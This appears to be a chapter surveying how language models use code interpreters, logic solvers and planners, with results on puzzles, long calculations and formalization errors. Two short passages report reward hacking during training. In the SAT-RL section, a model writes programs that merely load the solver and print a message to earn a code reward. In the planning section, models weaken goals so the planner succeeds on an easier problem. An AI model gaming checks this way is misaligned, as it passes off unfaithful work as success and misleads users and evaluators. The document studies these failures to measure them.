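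In one experiment, Qwen3-8B learned to use a Python interpreter through reinforcement learning. On 512 difficult competition problems with 256 attempts at each, 15.4% of the problems were solved only by the model with the interpreter, and 1.8% only by the text-only model. The text-only model appears to be the original Qwen3-8B, without the extra training, so the interpreter may not account for the whole gain.

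The interpreter helped even on problems that depended mainly on mathematical insight, where the gain was about 9 percentage points. In some examples, the model used code to test a guess before trying to prove it. The benefit therefore comes only partly from doing calculations too long to write out.

Writing a program might help a model because code is a clearer way to reason than prose. *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?* (Tong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) separates this possible benefit from the benefit of running the program. The study gave six language models 1,113 problems from 40 kinds of algorithmic task, including arithmetic, sorting and finding paths through networks. The models worked through each problem in prose, then wrote a program and worked out its result themselves. A Python interpreter then ran the same programs.

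| Method | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Reasoning in prose | 17.21 |
| Writing a program and simulating it | 17.37 |
| Writing a program and running it | 48.84 |

Writing code made almost no difference unless an interpreter ran it. In 33.08% of cases, the interpreter got the right answer from a program the model had simulated incorrectly. In 1.61%, the model was right but running its program did not give the correct answer. Some of the six models were large or of undisclosed size, so these percentages are not specific to small models. Even with the interpreter, about half of the answers were wrong, mostly because the programs were wrong or failed to run.

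### What solvers can and cannot do

Some problems require a search through many combinations. A satisfiability solver takes yes-or-no variables and the conditions they must meet, and either finds values that meet all the conditions or shows that none exist. The model has to write the conditions, and the solver does the search.

With 40 variables there are about 1.1 trillion combinations. A program that checks a billion a second would need about 18 minutes. A model that spent one token on each combination and wrote 100 tokens a second would need about 350 years. But each extra variable doubles the number of combinations, so the program's ten-million-fold speed advantage lets it handle only about 23 more variables in the same time. With 80 variables, the program would need about 38 million years.

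Solvers avoid most of this work by drawing conclusions from each choice and ruling out large groups of combinations at once. They often solve practical problems with many thousands of variables quickly. But satisfiability is NP-complete, so a fast method for all its cases would also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Unless such a method exists, any exact solver will take impractically long on some large problems, whether a language model or a person wrote the conditions.

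Mathematicians have proved a limit on a common type of solver without relying on this assumption. Many satisfiability solvers use resolution, a rule that combines two conditions to derive a third. In 1985 Armin Haken proved that resolution needs exponentially many steps to show that n + 1 pigeons cannot each have their own hole when there are n holes. A person can see this by counting. An integer programming solver, which works with sums and inequalities, can prove it just as easily if each hole's limit is written as a single inequality. For 21 pigeons and 20 holes, it adds up the conditions and finds that at least 21 places must be filled but at most 20 can be. How the model formulates the problem and which solver it uses can therefore matter more than the solver's speed.

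Tong and colleagues ran programs that could call PuLP, an optimization library. Some of the tasks were NP-hard, meaning at least as difficult as satisfiability. As the problems grew, the programs stayed much more accurate than written reasoning. That is good evidence for problems of the sizes tested, but exact search could still become too slow on larger or less favourable ones.

Theorem provers have a stricter limit because no program can decide, for every statement of first-order logic, whether it is provable. A prover may therefore run forever on a statement that has no proof. Some tasks also require long answers whatever tool the model uses. The Tower of Hanoi with 12 disks takes at least 4,095 moves, although a program can print them so that the model doesn't have to write each one.

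These limits do not favour a small model working alone. A transformer whose chain of thought grows at most polynomially with the problem's length can solve only problems that ordinary computers can also solve in polynomial time. If the solver fails on a problem, the model might still guess a valid solution, which would be easy to check. But to establish that no solution exists, it would need its own search or a shortcut, such as counting the pigeons in the pigeonhole problem.

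## Long calculations with and without code execution

A model that writes out a long calculation usually has to get every step right. If each step has a 99.9% chance of being correct and errors are independent, the chance of completing 1,000 steps without a mistake is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. For 10,000 steps it is about 0.005%. Raising that to 37% would take 99.99% accuracy per step, so a calculation ten times as long needs about one-tenth the error rate for the same chance of success.

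Ordinary benchmarks hide the effect of small error rates on long calculations because their questions take only a few dependent steps. A model can score 99% on such a test, but *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) points out that a system with a 1% error rate per step should fail about 100 steps into a million-step task.

Errors may also become more frequent as a calculation goes on. *The Deterministic Horizon* tests this with puzzles in which a model must find the moves that turn one arrangement of objects into another. GPT-4o solved 78% of the puzzles that need 10 moves, 34% of those that need 30, and fewer than 10% of those that need more than 50. The fitted error rate starts at 2% per step and rises by 0.1 percentage points with each further step, which gives 34% success at 30 moves. A constant 2% would give 55%. The paper attributes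 the rise to the model's attention, which spreads over more text as the solution grows, but the measured spreading accounts for only about 11% of the rise, so the cause remains uncertain.

The accuracy of the twelve models in the study fell below 50% at between 19 and 31 moves, depending on the model. Overall they solved 17% to 42% of the puzzles in writing and 76% to 94% with tools. Training them further on worked solutions of the ideal length raised accuracy by only 0.9 points, which is discouraging for distillation, though this tests only one training method. Solving these puzzles requires searching for the right moves, so a low score doesn't show whether a model lost track of the objects or picked a bad route.

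Running code reduces how much the model has to get right. The standard program for the Tower of Hanoi is about ten lines long. If it takes 100 tokens and the model gets each one right 99.9% of the time, the program is correct about 90% of the time, whether the puzzle has 5 disks or 20. The interpreter makes practically no mistakes running it. This gain in accuracy is separate from the token savings that Lin and Xu describe.

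The interpreter also reports some of the model's mistakes, so the model can try again. If half of a model's programs are right and the rest crash with an error message, at least one of three independent attempts succeeds 87.5% of the time. A program that runs but prints a wrong answer produces no error message, so the model still has to set up the problem correctly. Errors also start to accumulate again if the model has to retype a long result token by token.

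### Recovering a formula term by term

In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) designed a task in which only one next step is correct, to measure the effect of length without the search. OOD means "out of distribution", or unlike the training data. They published the study in February 2026 and later revised it.

The model has to reconstruct a formula that turns a row of bits into one output bit. Each term in the formula has its own switch bit and uses three of twelve data bits, and it equals 1 only if all four bits are 1. The output is 1 if an odd number of terms equal 1. The model receives the first g terms and 32 examples of inputs with their outputs, and must name the three data bits in the next term. In every example, the next term's switch bit is 1 and all later switch bits are 0.

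A solver first evaluates the known terms in each example and flips the output bit if an odd number of them equal 1. The result is the value of the new term. Wherever that value is 1, all three of the new term's data bits must be 1, so the solver keeps only the bits that are 1 in all of those examples.

A smaller case has five data bits and two known terms, A (bits 1, 2 and 4) and B (bits 2, 3 and 5). In the first example both switches are on, the data bits are 11011 and the output is 0. A equals 1 and B equals 0, so the solver flips the output to 1, and the new term's bits must be among 1, 2, 4 and 5. In the second example only B is switched on, the data bits are 10111 and the output is 1. B equals 0, so the output stays 1 and the new bits are among 1, 3, 4 and 5. Only bits 1, 4 and 5 are in both lists.

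Koplow and colleagues blocked three shortcuts:

- A model can't predict the next term from the earlier ones, because they drew each term independently at random. A guess is right 1 time in 220.
- Simple frequencies reveal little, because every example has the same number of 1s among its data bits, chosen so that any given term equals 1 about half the time.
- The examples are of little use without the known terms. Each earlier switch is on at random, so about half of the known terms scramble the output.

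The information left in a single example provably shrinks exponentially with the number of known terms that are switched on. This proof does not rule out patterns across the 32 examples, so the paper also simulates solvers that lack part of the information. With 31 or more known terms, none of these solvers could do the task.

They then tested Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters, each in a standard "instruct" version and a "thinking" version trained to reason at length. The 30B models are mixtures of experts with about 3 billion active parameters. Each model attempted 500 problems at each of six lengths, from no known terms to 31. Without code, the 4B instruct model was at chance even on the easiest problems, and the others started higher but fell close to chance by 31 terms. When the models could run code up to ten times per problem, the 4B thinking model kept high accuracy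 and the 30B thinking model became nearly perfect at the longer lengths. The instruct models also improved, but their accuracy still declined as the formulas grew.

Larger models failed later but just as badly. Koplow and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the same task at high reasoning effort:

| Known terms | Sol, no code | Sol, with code | Opus, no code | Opus, with code |
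|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

Server errors ended four more of Sol's attempts with code at 255 terms. Counting them as failures would lower its score from 96% to 88%. The study has no results between 15 and 127 terms for these two models, so it does not show where their accuracy begins to drop.

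The amount of work in each problem explains much of the fall. With 127 known terms, of which about half are switched on, a solver has to evaluate about 2,000 terms across the 32 examples. At 99.9% accuracy per term, it would get all of them right about 13% of the time. At the same accuracy, it would succeed 79% of the time with 15 known terms and under 2% of the time with 255. Every problem supplied the earlier terms correctly, so all of these errors occur within a single step of the reconstruction.

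This gap is measured but not proved. A fixed-depth circuit with majority gates could evaluate all the terms in parallel, count them and compare the examples, so the depth theorems do not rule out a network that answers immediately. The models still failed, including those that could write tens of thousands of tokens before answering.

### A working program that nothing runs

Koplow and colleagues also tested whether the 4B and 30B thinking models benefited from a program to follow, or from extra chances to revise, when no code could run. They started from runs in which a model had just solved a problem with 31 known terms by writing and running code. They left the program and its output in the model's input, told the model that no more code would run, and gave it new examples for the next term. The model could revise its answer up to three times.

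Both models' accuracy fell to about chance (0.45%). The 4B model's first answers were right 0.2% of the time, and its last revisions were never right. The 30B model's accuracy stayed at 0.4%. Even with a working program to follow, the models could not carry it out on about 500 terms by themselves. This matches what Tong and colleagues found when models simulated their own programs, but here the program had already produced a correct answer.

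Repeated execution helped the weaker model most. With 127 known terms, the 30B thinking model often needed to run code only once, while the 4B model's first program was often inadequate and needed several rounds of running and repair. At 31 terms, code execution increased token use by at most about 35%, in the 4B models, and the 30B models often used fewer tokens with code than without it.

### The dispute over the Tower of Hanoi

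The same question caused a public argument in 2025, after Apple researchers released *The Illusion of Thinking* in June (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). The study tested reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering, on four puzzles whose difficulty could be raised in small steps. The models included DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini. On the Tower of Hanoi, accuracy was high for small puzzles but collapsed at about seven or eight disks, and supplying the solution algorithm in the prompt made no real difference. Shojaee and colleagues took this as evidence that the models could not carry out logical procedures reliably.

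The collapse looks sudden partly because each added disk doubles the number of moves. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles, which take at least 255 moves. A constant accuracy of 99.3% per move would produce that score, along with 81% at five disks, 43% at seven, 3% at nine and 0.1% at ten. A model with this error rate would score close to zero soon after eight disks without having lost any ability. This may also explain why the algorithm did not help, since it specifies which moves to make but does not reduce the number the model has to write.

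In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply that credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, Lawsen (2025) blamed the Tower of Hanoi failures on the length of the output. At about ten tokens per move, a 64,000-token limit leaves room for 12 or 13 disks. Some models also stopped early, with remarks such as "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the 15-disk solution, they nearly always succeeded, using under 5,000 tokens, but he ran too few trials for firm statistics.

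Lawsen concedes that the collapse came well before the token limits. In their revised paper, Shojaee and colleagues report that most first mistakes come early, near move 40 with eight disks and within the first 100 moves with ten. This is strong evidence that the models did not fail by running out of tokens. It is also roughly what accumulating errors would produce, because a model that gets 99.3% of its moves right makes its first mistake after about 150 moves on average. Shojaee and colleagues also set DeepSeek-R1 to pick the most probable token every time, and the collapse remained, so random choice of tokens did not cause it. However, a model without randomness can still make mistakes.

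*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) confirmed that long outputs were only part of the problem. In a separate test, Gemini 2.5 Pro produced only a few Tower of Hanoi moves per request, starting each time from the position it had reached, and still began to fail at around eight disks.

The critics were also right about River Crossing, a puzzle in which pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat under rules about who may be left together. The original study included puzzles with more than five pairs and a boat for three, which have no solution. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable cases, and Gemini reliably moved 100 pairs in a boat for four. It had most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, so difficulty doesn't depend only on the number of moves. Shojaee and colleagues, who published the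 study at NeurIPS 2025, dropped the unsolvable puzzles from their revision. They note that most models had already failed at three pairs, which takes 11 moves.

### The puzzles with a Python interpreter

Song, Yue and Zhang (2025), in *Thinking Isn't an Illusion*, gave two pairs of models a Python interpreter and repeated the four puzzles, with five runs at each size from 3 to 13. Without it, no model solved a nine-disk Tower of Hanoi. With it, each model's score was the same at every size:

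| Puzzles solved with Python, out of 5 at each size | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3 | Qwen3 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Blocks World | 1 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| River Crossing | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Checker Jumping | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One would expect scores not to change with size if a program is either right for all sizes or wrong for all of them. The reasoning models wrote better programs than their standard counterparts on Blocks World, where the task is to rearrange stacks of blocks. When a model wrote code and then had to work out its output itself, it again solved no Tower of Hanoi puzzle with nine or more disks.

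The table's results for River Crossing and Checker Jumping need caution. Song, Yue and Zhang say that they kept the original boat sizes in River Crossing, which would make the larger puzzles unsolvable, so DeepSeek-R1's score of four out of five is hard to explain. In Checker Jumping, two groups of counters on a line have to swap places. With three on each side this takes only 15 moves, which a short search program can find. The failures therefore probably come from the programs the models wrote, or from how the researchers read their output, rather than from a limit of Python.

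Shojaee and colleagues reject tests with tools because they want to measure a model's own reasoning. They compare a model using tools to a pupil who solves an integral with software, which does not show that the pupil understands calculus. This objection is fair if the question is what the model understands, but it matters less to someone choosing between a small model alone and a small model with an interpreter, who needs to know which system gets the answer. However, none of the models in this exchange was small, since even the smallest, Qwen3, had 32 billion parameters.

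### Catching errors along the way

Errors accumulate only if nothing corrects them. Meyerson and colleagues split the Tower of Hanoi into single moves and gave each move to several fresh model calls, which received only the information needed for that move. The system accepted the first answer to lead every other answer by k votes. It also discarded responses with warning signs that often accompany wrong answers, such as a broken format. It solved the 20-disk puzzle, which took 1,048,575 moves, without an error, and relatively small models without long reasoning were enough.

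The arithmetic of voting explains why this works. Suppose that each call is right with probability p and that all the wrong calls agree on the same wrong move, which is the worst case. The right move then wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

With p at 99% and k = 3, voting picks the wrong move about once in a million moves, so the system completes the 20-disk puzzle about 34% of the time. With k = 4, it succeeds 99% of the time. Raising k by one makes errors about a hundred times rarer, while a single model would need to cut its own error rate a hundredfold to get the same improvement.

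This system is also a hybrid, although it has no code interpreter. Ordinary software carries the position from one call to the next and counts the votes, and a person has to define the steps in advance. A ten-line program would solve the puzzle with far less computation, as Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge. They used the puzzle to study long tasks in general, including ones that are hard to write as programs.

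By the same formula, voting fails when the right move is too unlikely. A right move with a probability of 40% wins 23% of the time with k = 3 and less than 2% of the time with k = 10, so more votes make the result worse. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found that this happens in practice. They gave models the correct strategy for Checker Jumping and asked for one move per call, without a code interpreter. Most moves had almost no errors, but on a few "hard steps" OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5.2 were wrong more than half the time. On the Tower of Hanoi, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on any move in puzzles of up to 12 disks, which is why voting works well there.

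A call that receives only the current position cannot detect that an earlier move was wrong. Pushkin and Abbé's method gives the model a chance to catch a mistake before committing to it. It first collects several one-move answers and accepts the move if they agree. If they differ, the model writes out the next eight moves from both the current position and the previous one. The method discards any sequence that contradicts the moves already made and takes a vote among the rest. This helps because a bad move often leads to a contradiction within a few moves.

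With 13 counters on each side, which takes 195 moves, o4-mini succeeded in 76% of runs with this method and in none with voting alone. With 17 on each side, which takes 323 moves, GPT-5.2 solved 80% of the puzzles with this method and none with voting alone. The hard steps differed between models, so combining models might remove more of them. These models were large or of undisclosed size, and small models may have more hard steps.

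### When tools made no difference

*Few-shot tool-use doesn't really work (yet)* (Jacovi, 2024) summarizes more than 340 experiments at Google with the models Flan-PaLM, Flan-UL2 and GPT-3. The models learned to use a calculator or a search engine only from a few examples in the prompt (few-shot learning). In almost all settings, tools did not improve the results on four sets of questions, which included school arithmetic and questions that combine several facts. Tools did not help on the harder questions either, such as those with difficult calculations or rare names. Some methods used up to ten times as many tokens as answering without tools.

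The result is credible because the models without tools could answer in any way, including by imitating the tool in their own text. Many earlier studies required such models to use the tool-using method's format, which may have hurt their performance.

Question length explains part of the difference from the later results. *The Deterministic Horizon* notes that most school arithmetic problems take few steps. A model that is 99% accurate per step completes five steps correctly 95% of the time, so a perfect calculator can raise its accuracy by at most five points. A model that misunderstands the question gains nothing from exact arithmetic. A single problem in the formula task of Koplow and colleagues may require thousands of small operations, so the models have much more to gain.

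Jacovi considered training models to use tools more promising than showing them examples, and developers now routinely train models this way, including small ones. In *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter*, Payoungkhamdee, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2026) trained models of 7 and 8 billion parameters to write code, run it and respond to the result, first by imitation and then by rewarding correct answers. Adding examples in which the model checks its results and abandons failed attempts improved two of the three models. Qwen2.5-7B gained 10.7% in the reward stage, but Qwen3-8B did worse than with standard training.

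Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *BeyondBench*, measured how much a more recent family of models relies on tools. Their software generates new problems of 44 kinds, from adding up lists to Sudoku, so the models cannot have memorized the answers. Without tools, overall accuracy fell by 16.81% for GPT-5, 15.86% for GPT-5-mini and 43.95% for GPT-5-nano, the smallest of the three. OpenAI does not publish the models' sizes, but the pattern fits Koplow and colleagues' finding that smaller models failed on shorter formulas.

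Tools can improve a model's final answers without improving its reasoning. *From Proof to Program* (2025) reports that tools raised final-answer accuracy by up to 19.3 percentage points. But the models with tools gave shallower explanations, and their reasoning became less coherent the more often they called a tool. This matters to a user who needs a proof and not just a number, because a program that checks a million cases may give the right answer without showing why it is right.

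## Logic puzzles and planning with a symbolic solver

A model using a symbolic solver only has to state the conditions that an answer must meet, whereas with a Python interpreter it usually has to write out a method for finding the answer. Solvers suit logic puzzles, timetables and plans, where a few sentences of conditions can leave billions of combinations to search. But the model still has to translate the problem into those conditions correctly.

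### From clues to constraints

He and Wang (2025), in *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?*, show models how to write such a translation with a three-house puzzle. Arnold, Eric and Peter live in houses 1 to 3, numbered from left to right. Each has a different lunch (pizza, spaghetti or grilled cheese) and a different favourite colour (red, white or yellow). There are five clues:

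1. The people who like red and yellow live next to each other.
2. The spaghetti eater likes yellow.
3. The pizza eater lives next to the person who likes red.
4. Peter lives directly to the left of the spaghetti eater.
5. Eric eats spaghetti.

The names can go in six orders, and so can the lunches and the colours, which makes 216 arrangements. The model's program declares nine unknowns, one for each name, lunch and colour, each standing for a house number. Clue 4 becomes Peter = spaghetti − 1, and clue 1 becomes |red − yellow| = 1. Three more constraints require that no two names, no two lunches and no two colours share a house number.

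The solver then searches. Clues 2 and 5 put Eric, spaghetti and yellow in the same house, and clue 4 rules out house 1, because Peter must live to the left of it. If they were in house 2, red would be in house 1 or 3, and the pizza, which is next to red, would be in house 2, where the spaghetti already is. The solver abandons this branch and tries house 3. Red must then be in house 2 and pizza in house 1, which puts Arnold in house 1 and Peter in house 2. Finally, the program turns the numbers back into an answer in words.

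### A correct answer to the wrong puzzle

Suppose the model confuses left and right and writes Peter = spaghetti + 1. The other four clues stay true if the street is reversed, so the solver again finds exactly one arrangement, with Eric in house 1, Peter in house 2 and Arnold in house 3. This answer satisfies every constraint the model wrote, but two of the three houses are wrong. If the model leaves out clue 4, four arrangements fit the remaining clues, and the solver may return any of them.

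Other mistakes are easier to catch. If the model writes red = yellow for clue 1, this contradicts the rule that the colours differ, and the solver reports that no solution exists. According to *Sequent-Prover* (2026), Z3, a widely used solver, returns an error if it cannot parse the input, and "unknown" if its procedure is incomplete or runs out of time. The model can then try again, as it can after an interpreter's error message. But if the solver can solve a mistranslated puzzle, the model gets no sign that anything is wrong. Researchers therefore distinguish invalid formalizations, which the solver rejects, from semantic errors, which it accepts.

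### Accuracy by puzzle size

He and Wang tested GPT-4o and CodeLlama, an older 13-billion-parameter model for writing code, on ZebraLogic, a benchmark of 1,000 house puzzles. It has 40 puzzles of each size, from two houses with two features to six houses with six. A puzzle with H houses and F features has (H!)^F possible arrangements, which ranges from 4 to about 1.4 × 10^17. The prompt contained one solved puzzle, with each sentence of the problem as a comment above the code that translated it. If the program had a syntax error, the model could try up to ten times.

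The table shows the percentage of puzzles that GPT-4o solved, first by reasoning in writing and then by writing a Python program that called a constraint solver:

| Houses | 2 features | 3 features | 4 features | 5 features | 6 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 90 → 100 | 82.5 → 97.5 | 70 → 97.5 |
| 3 | 65 → 92.5 | 37.5 → 87.5 | 25 → 90 | 30 → 87.5 | 12.5 → 72.5 |
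| 4 | 45 → 100 | 20 → 75 | 12.5 → 75 | 0 → 75 | 2.5 → 65 |
| 5 | 12.5 → 90 | 0 → 70 | 2.5 → 62.5 | 0 → 42.5 | 0 → 30 |
| 6 | 7.5 → 87.5 | 0 → 50 | 0 → 17.5 | 0 → 15 | 0 → 12.5 |

Without the solver, accuracy depends mostly on the number of possible arrangements. GPT-4o solved 70% of puzzles with two houses and six features, which allow 64 arrangements, but 7.5% of puzzles with six houses and two features, which allow 518,400. With the solver, it solved 97.5% and 87.5%, respectively.

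The solver's advantage shrinks on the largest puzzles, probably in part because these have more clues to translate, and translation errors accumulate. Some searches may also have taken too long, since the worst cases are hard even for a solver.

GPT-4o using Python averaged 71.7% over all sizes with the worked example in the prompt and 38.1% without it, compared with 28.2% for written reasoning. Without the example, models tended to write step-by-step code that skipped parts of the reasoning, instead of listing the constraints and leaving that work to the solver.

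He and Wang also had the models write Prolog, a logic programming language, and GPT-4o's average fell to 58.8%. Nearly all of the drop came from eight of the larger puzzle sizes, on which Prolog ran out of stack memory and scored zero. On the other 17 sizes, GPT-4o averaged about 86% with Prolog and 88% with Python. CodeLlama's Prolog programs failed on the same eight sizes, which suggests that the programs' search method caused the failures. The example program placed every name, lunch and colour before checking any clue, so Prolog had a very large number of arrangements to search.

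With Python, CodeLlama solved 35.2% of the puzzles, more than GPT-4o (28.2%) or Claude 3.5 Sonnet (33.4%) solved by reasoning in writing. So a weak model with a solver can beat a much stronger model without one. GPT-4o with the same solver solved twice as many puzzles as CodeLlama, so the solver did not make up for the weaker model's poorer translations.

### Where written reasoning did better

The solver lowered GPT-4o's scores on problems that need little search. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic questions, GPT-4o answered 94.6% correctly when it reasoned in text and 87.7% with Python. Programs helped it only when the questions contained very large numbers, where the best program-based version scored 78.0% against 69.1% for text, the same advantage code execution showed in long calculations. CodeLlama improved on the ordinary questions too, from 22.1% to 38.9%, because its own reasoning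 was poor.

The largest loss came on EntailmentBank, whose questions require a model to combine everyday scientific statements. GPT-4o scored 81.8% when it reasoned in writing and 27.4% when it used Prolog. One question asks which measurement is best expressed in light-years, and one of the 25 supplied statements is that stars are light-years apart. Reasoning in writing, GPT-4o answered "the distance between stars". For Prolog, it translated all the statements into facts, then added a rule that looks for a measure of how far an object moves. This rule can return only "distance moved" and "distance travelled". The model had to invent a formal definition of what makes a unit suitable for a measurement because the statements don't include one, and its definition was poor.

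He and Wang conclude that solvers help when a problem states nearly all the relevant information and requires a large search. Their GPT-4o results fit this conclusion well, but GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models are much better at written reasoning.

### Choosing a solver and writing for it

Different solvers handle different kinds of problem, so a general system also has to pick one. *Adaptive LLM-Symbolic Reasoning via Dynamic Logical Solver Composition* (Xu, Beckmann and colleagues, 2025) mixed five sets of problems, including rule-based deductions, ordering puzzles and matching patients to clinical trials. A language model identified the type of each problem, software selected one of four solvers, and the model translated the problem for that solver.

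| Model | Picked the right solver (%) | Correct by written reasoning (%) | Correct with solver (%) | Correct with solver after training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.0 | 65.1 | 92.1 | not trained |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 97.7 | 60.8 | 12.6 | 50.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 92.9 | 53.2 | 26.2 | 59.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8 | 42.0 | 8.0 | 41.0 |

Qwen2.5-7B chose solvers about as well as GPT-4o, but most of its translations into the solvers' input languages failed. Invalid formalizations caused 60% to 80% of the small models' errors. Xu and colleagues attribute the invalid formalizations to the rarity of these languages in training data. GPT-4o seldom wrote invalid code, and most of its errors were semantic.

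Training the small models on about 5,000 translations by GPT-4o raised their scores by 33 to 38 points. Even so, only the code-specialized version of Qwen did better with the solvers than by reasoning in writing. Qwen2.5-7B would have been more accurate without the solvers.

The averages hide large differences between types of problem. On puzzles about the order of seven objects, the solver raised GPT-4o from 67.9% to 95.6%, and the trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B reached 74.2%, compared with 40.5% when it reasoned in writing. Each puzzle has a short, explicit statement and 5,040 possible orders. On FOLIO, a set of expert-written deductions in natural English, GPT-4o scored 69.1% with a theorem prover, but 76.0% when it answered directly from a prompt that named the type of reasoning. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B fell from 45.4% in writing to 3.1% with the prover, even after training.

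### Training small models to translate

More training data helps with grammar but less with meaning. Thatikonda, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Symbolic Translation of Language Models for Logical Reasoning*, trained four models of 3 to 4 billion parameters to write first-order logic, a formal language with terms for "all" and "some". GPT-4o translated passages from ProofWriter, whose sentences follow simple patterns, and the theorem prover Prover9 checked the syntax. The training set also included the few translations available for FOLIO. The table shows how often Qwen3-4B's translations ran, and how often they gave the right answer, before and after this training:

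| Test set | Ran, before (%) | Correct, before (%) | Ran, after (%) | Correct, after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 42.7 | 35.5 | 95.0 | 92.8 |
| FOLIO | 6.4 | 3.4 | 60.1 | 40.4 |
| ProntoQA (not in training) | 2.8 | 1.2 | 62.2 | 51.6 |
| ProverQA (not in training) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 64.8 | 40.8 |

Nearly every ProofWriter translation that ran gave the right answer, but a third of the FOLIO translations that ran gave the wrong one. The overall FOLIO score of 40.4% is also not far above the 33.3% expected from guessing randomly among the three possible answers (true, false and uncertain).

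Many of the remaining errors were inconsistencies, such as writing Sees(Tiger, Mouse) in one line and Sees(Mouse) in another, which leaves the prover without a fixed number of arguments for Sees. Thatikonda and colleagues had the models list the terms they would use before writing the formulas in a separate step. This raised Qwen3-4B's score on ProntoQA from 51.6% to 64.4% but made little difference on most other tests.

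A simpler language also makes translation easier. In *The Bicameral Model*, Flamant, Ghai and Shimizu (2026) designed a language for house puzzles in which "bob.color=red;" states a fact. They linked two copies of Qwen3-0.6B through a small trained network that passes signals between their internal layers. One copy wrote the answer while the other wrote constraints and received Z3's replies. The pair solved 1.7 times as many ZebraLogic puzzles as one copy alone.

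In *SAT-RL*, Sun and Meel (2026) reward a model for translating a puzzle faithfully into logic as well as for answering it correctly. They trained Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters on SATBench, whose puzzles ask whether a set of conditions can all hold at once. A language model wrote each puzzle from a logical formula, so the correct translation is known. Training began with examples of solver programs and continued with reinforcement learning. A correct answer earned 1 point, "I don't know" earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost slightly more than 1 point. A formula equivalent to the original earned another point, with small rewards for code that ran and for the right format.

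Z3 tests whether two formulas are equivalent by searching for a case that satisfies one but not the other. If no such case exists, they are equivalent. This test would catch the left-right mistake in the three-house puzzle, because the arrangement with Eric in house 1 satisfies the mistaken constraints but violates the correct ones.

On new SATBench puzzles, the 9-billion-parameter model improved from 14.1% to 97.2%, and the 4-billion-parameter model from 19.8% to 85.4%. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 92.0% and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 93.0%. The small models' starting scores understate their ability, since fewer than a fifth of the 9-billion-parameter model's answers were in a readable format. A fairer baseline for the 97.2% is the 83.5% that the same model reached when trained to use code without any reward for solvers or faithful formulas.

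Without the reward for equivalent formulas, the share of faithful translations fell from 94.0% to 80.6%, while accuracy fell only from 97.2% to 91.2%. Some wrong formulas still gave the correct yes-or-no answer. The model had also learned to get the reward for working code by writing programs that only loaded the solver and printed a message.

The trained 9-billion-parameter model also improved from 33.9% to 59.9% on Enigmata, a collection of other kinds of puzzles, where Claude Sonnet 5 scored 72.5%. The equivalence reward requires the true formula for every training problem, which nobody has for ordinary requests. Each SATBench puzzle also comes with a mapping between the things it mentions and the variables in the formula, which makes translation easier.

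Another approach avoids translating the clues. In *SymStep*, Usmanova, Gao and colleagues (2026) have a model state one deduction at a time, such as "Alice has the cat". A small program rejects any deduction that contradicts earlier ones, fills in whatever follows by elimination, and suggests which unknown to work on next. Claude Haiku solved 97% of 35 ZebraLogic puzzles this way, but the evidence is weak because the samples are tiny and the reported score of 0% for Haiku's ordinary written reasoning, even on easy puzzles, is hard to believe. The program also doesn't check deductions against the clues, so it accepts a misreading that fits the earlier deductions.

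### Plans that solve an easier problem

Planning has the same weakness as logic puzzles, and training can make it worse. Planners usually take input in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. One file lists the possible actions with their conditions and effects, and another gives the starting state and the goal. If a user asks for block A on block B and block B on block C, but the goal in the file includes only A on B, the planner returns a valid plan for an easier task.

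Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans*, measured how often this happens. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with reinforcement learning and no human-written examples, and tested it on four planning domains, such as stacking blocks and delivering packages. When the model was rewarded only if the planner found a plan, the planner found one for 39.8% of tasks. But 35.7% of those plans solved a different problem from the one in the text, so only 25.6% of tasks had a faithful solution. The most common fault was a weakened goal. Others were missing constraints, wrong object types and wrongly defined actions.

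The full method uses one model to write the PDDL files, predict whether the planner will accept them, and repair them up to five times using the planner's error messages. The planner then found plans for 70.8% of tasks, and 66.3% of tasks had a faithful solution, so 6.4% of the successful plans did not solve the intended problem. The same 7-billion-parameter model solved 15.5% of tasks when it wrote plans directly. GPT-4o, without special training, reached 35.5% when translating tasks for a planner, or 28.3% counting only faithful solutions.

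It isn't obvious why this method reduces unfaithful plans, since the prediction step learns from the planner's verdicts, which do not depend on what the user asked for. Zhang and colleagues argue that training has less freedom to exploit the planner because the three jobs share about 95% of the model's weights, but their proof simplifies how training works. The paper's results for the version without the prediction step are also inconsistent. On a set of block puzzles with disguised names, it solved none in one test and 13% faithfully in another. The 6.4% figure therefore needs replication. Planners distilled into small models, which the next section covers, can inherit the same faults from their teachers.

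### Reasoning models that solve the puzzle themselves

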